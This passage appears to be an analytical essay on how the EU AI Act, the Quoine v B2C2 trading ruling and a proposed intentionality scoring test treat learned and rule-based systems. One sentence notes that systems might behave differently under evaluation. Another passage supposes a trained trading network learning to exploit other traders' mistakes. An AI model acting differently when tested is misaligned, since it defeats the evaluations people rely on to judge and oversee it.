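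The small network trained to replace the thermostat probably counts as an AI system, because engineers built it with machine learning. It might be too simple to count, since the European Commission excludes systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match. If it does count, two devices that switch the boiler identically have different legal statuses. Copying the network's responses into a list would not obviously change this, because the rules in the list would come from training and not solely from people. Only the network's list might fall under the Act, even though it would match the designer's list line for line for the temperatures that occur in the house.

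The route planner has the clearest objective of the three, because its destination is written into it and it compares routes by how well they get there. It seems to qualify as an AI system because it uses a search method, but it also resembles the excluded chess program, since it is hand-written and looks ahead. On a mechanistic account of goals, the case for saying it has a goal is much stronger than for a network that has learned two thresholds, even though the network is more likely to count as an AI system.

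The monitor in the third system would not qualify on its own, but it can still matter legally. Under the EU AI Act's Article 3, as amended in 2026, a part of a product or of an AI system can be a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The monitor would fit this description, whether or not it learned anything, if its lower limit protects the residents from dangerous cold.

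Some hybrid systems are harder to classify, such as An and colleagues' original heating controller, which combined a learned model with an optimiser. The European Commission excludes a satellite system that predicts network traffic with machine learning and then allocates power and bandwidth, provided that it performs about as well as established methods. But the Commission includes systems that use machine learning to predict energy consumption. The heating controller resembles both, so its status might depend on how much better it works than older controllers, which does not affect whether it has a goal.

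*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent, but it lists systems that respond through condition-action rules as one of three common kinds. A thermostat can therefore be an agent in the technical literature without being an AI system under EU law.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

In most contract disputes, judges can ask what each side knew when it made the agreement. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a case in which computer programs had made the contracts and no human knew about them until afterwards.

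Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. Its own program placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, so it could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped offering new trades between ether and bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

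The best price available came from B2C2, another trader. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would keep running if it found too few orders. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, they were worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

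Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows this. A court can also set it aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Applying these rules to an offer made by a program requires deciding whose knowledge counts.

The judge at the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, said that the programs had "no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender. The relevant intention with a blender is that of the cook who switches it on. Trading software follows instructions written earlier, so the court considered the programmer's knowledge instead.

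Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They asked whether Boonen had written the program knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept its offer, and intending to exploit this. They also considered what he learned later, because someone might discover such a mistake and leave a program running to profit from it. The judges accepted that Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he hadn't known about the fault at Quoine. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. B2C2 therefore won on the contracts, though it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

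Jonathan Mance dissented, objecting that this test could hardly ever be met because a programmer would have to foresee either the particular error or that every sale at the fallback price would result from an error. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen evidently did, since he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he thought that traders who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

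The majority found it artificial to imagine what the traders would have thought if they had met, because the traders had chosen to let programs trade for them. That is a serious objection if traders value certainty above all. But courts often ask what a reasonable person would have understood, and here the court had little need to imagine a reaction because it had evidence of Boonen's actual one.

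### What the ruling leaves open for learned systems

The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, by which it meant that the same input always produces the same output. It then restated this to say that the program only follows its programming and cannot "develop its own responses to varying conditions". These are different properties, since a neural network with frozen weights also gives the same output for the same input, although nobody wrote its responses.

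The ruling depends much more on the programmer having chosen the program's rules than on the program being deterministic. If Boonen had made the fallback price vary at random between 9 and 11 bitcoin, the program would no longer have been deterministic, but his reasons for choosing that range would have been just as relevant. If B2C2 had instead used a trained network, it might have learned to ask for 10 bitcoin when few orders were left because high prices had sometimes succeeded in training. Once engineers froze the network, it would have been deterministic, but no programmer would have chosen that price.

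A court could still adapt the majority's approach. The judges said that a programmer need not foresee the details of a mistake, so a later court could ask whether the engineers knew that training would reward the network for exploiting other traders' mistakes. It could also ask what the people running the network noticed before the trade. Mance's test could be applied unchanged, because it concerns the circumstances of the trade, regardless of how a program arrived at its offer.

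The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article about how Singapore's courts might deal with such systems, uses that phrase for algorithms whose output may vary when the input stays the same, and gives systems trained by certain kinds of machine learning as examples. This conflates non-determinism with learning. If varying output is the test, the thermostat with random flips would have a mind of its own and the frozen trading network would not.

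*AI and the Law* (2025), a paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, similarly describes older rule-based systems as more predictable because the same input produces the same output, and contrasts them with models that learn. The Commission is right that people can often predict what written rules will do more easily, but this is because they can read the rules. The paper raises questions for discussion and makes no proposals for reform.

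### Scoring intent from behaviour

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like someone who acts intentionally, without claiming that such a system is conscious or should be a legal person. They worry that a system might cause harm through a chain of actions that no developer or user intended, so that courts find nobody with the state of mind the law requires for liability.

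Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five traits:

- **Purpose:** it keeps to a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- **Volition:** it starts actions without a prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** it sticks to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together.

The average places a system at one of five levels, from level 0 for averages below 1 to level 4 for averages of 3.6 or more. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a program that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision might average about 3, which would put it at level 3. They would require a lawyer to approve important clauses. They think responsibility can usually be traced to a developer, a user or whoever set the system up at the lowest levels, where systems mostly react to their input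 or follow fixed rules.

A system gets the lowest score for purpose if it has "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". The thermostat just reacts, but it stores a set-point, so it meets only the second condition. Evaluators who observe only behaviour could not tell whether a reactive device contains such a value. They might also disagree about the thermostat's other scores. It has no foresight, but it could get 4 points for commitment because it never abandons its task. With 0 for everything else, it would average 0.8 and be at level 0. An evaluator who also gave it 3 points for purpose, because it keeps to 20 °C when someone opens a window, would get an average of 1.4 and put it at level 1.

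Unlike the EU definition, the test treats devices with the same policy alike, so the network that replaced the thermostat would get the same scores as the thermostat. A hand-written planner that anticipated problems and finished long tasks after interruptions could reach level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari think designers can adjust intentional behaviour, for example by limiting a system's memory or how far ahead it plans.

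Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested whether different evaluators would agree, and they warn that systems might behave differently under evaluation. Averaging the scores can also hide dangerous combinations. A system that scores 3 on every trait averages 3, but so does one with no foresight, a 3 for coherence and a 4 for each of the other traits. The second system would pursue its objective persistently without anticipating any harm. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, which would reveal this difference.

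### Coverage, responsibility and intent

Legislators need a test for which products a law covers that manufacturers can apply before they sell anything. It is usually easier to establish whether a company used machine learning than whether its product has a goal, and excluding simple software saves many companies from having to assess their products. Even so, the European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the AI Act. A test that works well for these purposes can still exclude a thermostat and cover the trained system that replaces it.

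To decide who is responsible for harm, a court needs someone who can answer for it. A dog that steals food has a goal, but its owner has to answer for the theft. The Law Commission, quoted by the legal news site Legal Cheek, says that AI systems "can neither be sued or prosecuted" because they lack legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and appear in court. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports the Commission's worry that sometimes "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm a system causes. The Commission discusses giving some AI systems legal personality as a radical option, though it thinks current systems may not be advanced enough. This would let victims sue the system without changing what it does.

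Intent is closer to goal-directedness, but courts usually ask about it to judge a person's conduct. B2C2's program may have had the goal of trading at a profit, at least on a behavioural account, but proving this would not have shown whether Boonen knew that other traders were making a mistake. Similarly, if the European Commission revised its guidelines to include chess programs that use minimax, their makers might have new legal duties, but the programs would still choose moves in the same way.
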